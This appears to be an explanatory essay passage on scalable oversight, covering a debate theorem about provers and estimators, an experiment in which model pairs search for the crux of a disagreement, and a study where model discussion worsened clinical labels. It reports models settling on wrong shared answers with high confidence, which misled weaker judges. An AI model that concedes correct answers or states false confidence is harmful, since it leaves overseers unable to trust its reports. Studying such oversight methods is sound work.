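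In the example, B knows that one of the ten ranges contains a factor but not which one, so it gives each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. Suppose A picks a range at random and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten, the range contains no factor and A gains 0.1 points. Otherwise A loses 0.9 points, so on average it gains nothing. A can gain on average only by knowing more than B about where the factor is. The main theorem shows that B can keep this average gain small by using more computing power than A, though not vastly more.

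A false argument therefore loses on average even if nobody can find the flaw. A true argument is sure to win only if the prover can answer every smaller claim the argument relies on and the argument is *stable*. An argument is stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most probability ε of being judged wrongly, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ·ε, where ρ is a modest fixed number.

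Suppose 20 of 30 studies find that a drug works. The majority disappears only if at least five of the 20 are wrong, so a 5% doubt about each study can create at most a 20% doubt about the majority, and ρ is 4. An argument with 20 steps that all have to be right has a ρ of 20, because a 5% doubt about each step could make it certain that at least one is wrong. The estimator can therefore defeat a correct argument of this kind by giving each step a slightly low probability.

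The average reward guaranteed to a correct prover also shrinks with depth. It is only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels, or 1/256 when ρ = 4 and d = 3. The bound on the estimator's work grows eightfold with each extra claim per level, which limits the prover to splitting a claim into a few parts at a time. The theorems concern training, where rewards average out over many debates, so they don't guarantee the right ruling in any single dispute. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem.

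### Looking for the crux together

Experiments with debate have had mixed results. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reviews two studies in which judges answered questions about long texts, drawn from the same collection. Debate helped the judges in one study but not in the other. In most of the successful experiments, the judge could not see the text, according to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Jiang and colleagues tested a harder situation, in which the judge sees everything but knows less than the models.

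They also tested an alternative to debate, based on a technique for resolving disagreements between people. Both sides look for the *crux*, the premise or step their disagreement depends on, instead of defending fixed positions. For up to five turns, each model reads the other's answer and reasoning, lists every point on which they conflict, decides which model has the better argument on each, and then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The conversation ends when the models agree, and the judge then gives the final answer.

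In one example, the task is to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once, and to name the correct intermediate result. GPT-4o chose 6, and its working was 3 × 7 + 3 = 24. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. The disagreement comes down to whether the working uses all four numbers, and anyone can see by counting that GPT-4o's leaves out a 7. The models took three turns to reach this point. In the first, each adopted the other's answer, in the second they swapped back, and in the third Claude pointed out the missing 7.

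Jiang and colleagues collected 620 multiple-choice questions from three expert-level collections, GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. On each question, two models had disagreed and exactly one was right. Two smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, served as judges. In the "separate advice" condition, the judge read arguments from the two models that had disagreed, neither of which had seen the other's arguments.

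| How the answer was chosen | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Separate advice | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Joint search for the crux | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Always the stronger model's answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Debate was no better at choosing between the two models' answers than a coin toss, which would have been right half the time. Searching for the crux did much better on average, but slightly worse than always accepting the answer of the stronger model in each pair, Claude or Kimi.

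If an error costs $1,000, the conversations between GPT-4o and Claude would have cost the operator $79 more per dispute than accepting Claude's answer. Those between GLM and Kimi would have saved $27 per dispute, before subtracting the price of the calls. That gain could be due to chance, because there were only 253 questions for that pair.

But an operator doesn't always know which model is stronger. Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison on a subset of questions for which each model in a pair was right about half the time, so always trusting one of them would have given about 50% accuracy. On these questions, the search for the crux averaged 59% and beat debate in 11 of 12 combinations of models, judge and question collection. The conversation therefore brought out some evidence about who was right, though an operator who has already settled a sample of past disputes may learn more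 from knowing which model usually wins.

#### When both models settle on the wrong answer

The judges in this experiment rarely had to choose between competing answers. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the models reached agreement on 607 of the 619 questions with a completed conversation, and the judge accepted the shared answer on 605 of them. Only 390 of the final answers were right. Even if the other 14 questions all ended in errors, the judge must have approved a wrong shared answer on at least 215 questions, more than a third of the total, although one of the models had started with the right answer each time.

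Jiang and colleagues call this an *agreement trap*. It was most common when GPT-4o and Claude discussed Humanity's Last Exam. Claude had answered 64% of those questions correctly beforehand, but only about 38% of the final answers were correct, compared with 57% after separate advice. Mistakes in the exam's answer key may explain some of these apparent errors, but they don't easily explain why talking to GPT-4o made Claude's answers so much worse.

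The models' stated confidence would not have exposed the traps. Jiang and colleagues treated "high" confidence as a probability of 75% and calculated Brier scores. A model that always stated high confidence would score 0.06 when it ended up right and 0.56 when it ended up wrong. The models actually scored 0.07 to 0.14 when right and 0.41 to 0.55 when wrong, so they were nearly as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

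The search for the crux also helped the weakest judges most. For GPT-4o and Claude, it beat debate by 6.3 points on average with the weakest judge on each collection, but debate was about three points ahead with the two stronger judges. A judge who can follow the arguments may learn something from hearing both sides that she would miss once one side has given in. These models are all old, and newer ones may give up correct answers less readily.

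### When discussion made the labels worse

In *Automated Detection and Classification of Delusion-related Content in Naturalistic Audio Diaries*, Chen, Tauscher and colleagues (2026) asked language models vaguer questions, about transcripts of audio diaries by people who tend to believe that others want to harm them. The models had to decide whether a transcript contained a delusion and of what kind, how the speaker felt about it, and what the speaker did in response. Two clinical psychologists had labelled the same transcripts, and a third person had resolved their disagreements.

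GLM-4.6 and GPT-OSS chose the same kind of delusion for 91 of 122 transcripts and disagreed on the other 31. For these, a third model, Qwen-3, either decided immediately or first let the two discuss the case for up to two turns. The table gives the F1 score on those 31 transcripts, where 1 means a perfect match with the human labels.

| What the models had to label | GLM-4.6 alone | GPT-OSS alone | Ruling without discussion | Ruling after discussion |
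|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether there was a delusion | 0.769 | 0.833 | 0.800 | 0.667 |
| Kind of delusion | 0.615 | 0.603 | 0.618 | 0.545 |
| Emotional response | 0.409 | 0.612 | 0.590 | 0.500 |
| Behaviour | 0.606 | 0.567 | 0.571 | 0.629 |

Discussion lowered the score on everything except behaviour. With so few transcripts, a few changed labels could produce differences of this size, but the discussions suggest a cause. In one diary, the speaker felt that people were searching for information online to use against them, but also recognised that such thoughts were irrational. GPT-OSS correctly labelled this as a persecutory delusion. GLM-4.6 objected that someone who has doubts doesn't hold a fixed belief. GPT-OSS conceded in its first reply, and Qwen-3 confirmed the wrong label.

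Chen and colleagues call the method a debate, but they told both models to concede if the other's reasoning was better. Permission to concede therefore can't fully explain the good results with GLM and Kimi. In the number puzzle, Claude could point to a missing 7, but nothing in the diary could show GPT-OSS or GLM-4.6 which of them was right.

The discussion narrowed the disagreement to whether a speaker's doubts rule out a delusion. The models were the wrong judges of that question because the answer depends on how the psychologists want to use the label. The psychologists could have settled it in a minute, for this transcript and every later one like it. Some of the other disputed transcripts may have no clear answer. Before the third person stepped in, the two psychologists had agreed on whether there was a delusion at all in only 62% of transcripts.

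Chen and colleagues recommend a majority vote of the three models instead. Across the 122 transcripts, voting scored 0.779 on identifying the kind of delusion, compared with 0.765 for discussion and 0.777 for GLM-4.6, the best single model. Voting is simpler and does less harm than discussion, but it barely improves on GLM-4.6 alone.

### Which disagreements can be narrowed

Narrowing helps only if the cheaper judge can check the question that remains. The client could divide 561 by 3, and a person could look up a version number. If that question is how a court would interpret a clause, the operator still needs a lawyer, though perhaps for ten minutes instead of two hours.

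The two sides must also be working on the same problem. The servers ran the same program from the same starting point, but two language models may interpret a question differently, so the operator should first compare their interpretations. If A describes what the parties to a contract intended and B describes what a court would decide, their arguments share no step to check. Once the interpretations match, the operator can ask each model to list its premises and steps before it sees the other's, much as a fact-checker splits a text into claims. The lists also preserve the original disagreement in case one model later changes its answer to agree with the other.

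Finally, narrowing works only if there is a flaw that someone can locate. Suppose A diagnoses lupus because of a positive antibody test, and B suspects a virus because it thinks the result was a false positive. Repeating the test may settle the dispute. But if A and B weigh a dozen weak signs differently, no single sign decides the matter, and a rheumatologist has to review the whole file. An argument from many independent signs can be stable in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' sense and still have no crux, or single step on which the conclusion depends. An argument with an obvious crux is easier to narrow, but it fails completely if that step is wrong.

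Before paying to settle a supposed crux, the operator can ask each model separately what it would conclude if the point went against it. If one model would still diagnose lupus after a negative test, the test isn't the crux, and the operator doesn't need to pay for it.

A narrowed question can be worth asking even if it often fails to decide the case, just as tests can be worth running before a maintainer reads the code. If repeating the antibody test costs $50 and an hour of the rheumatologist's time costs $200, the test pays for itself when it correctly settles more than a quarter of such disputes. But if the operator counted a dispute as settled whenever the two models came to agree, the success rate would look excellent, as it did for the 607 shared answers, and the cost calculation would leave out the errors.
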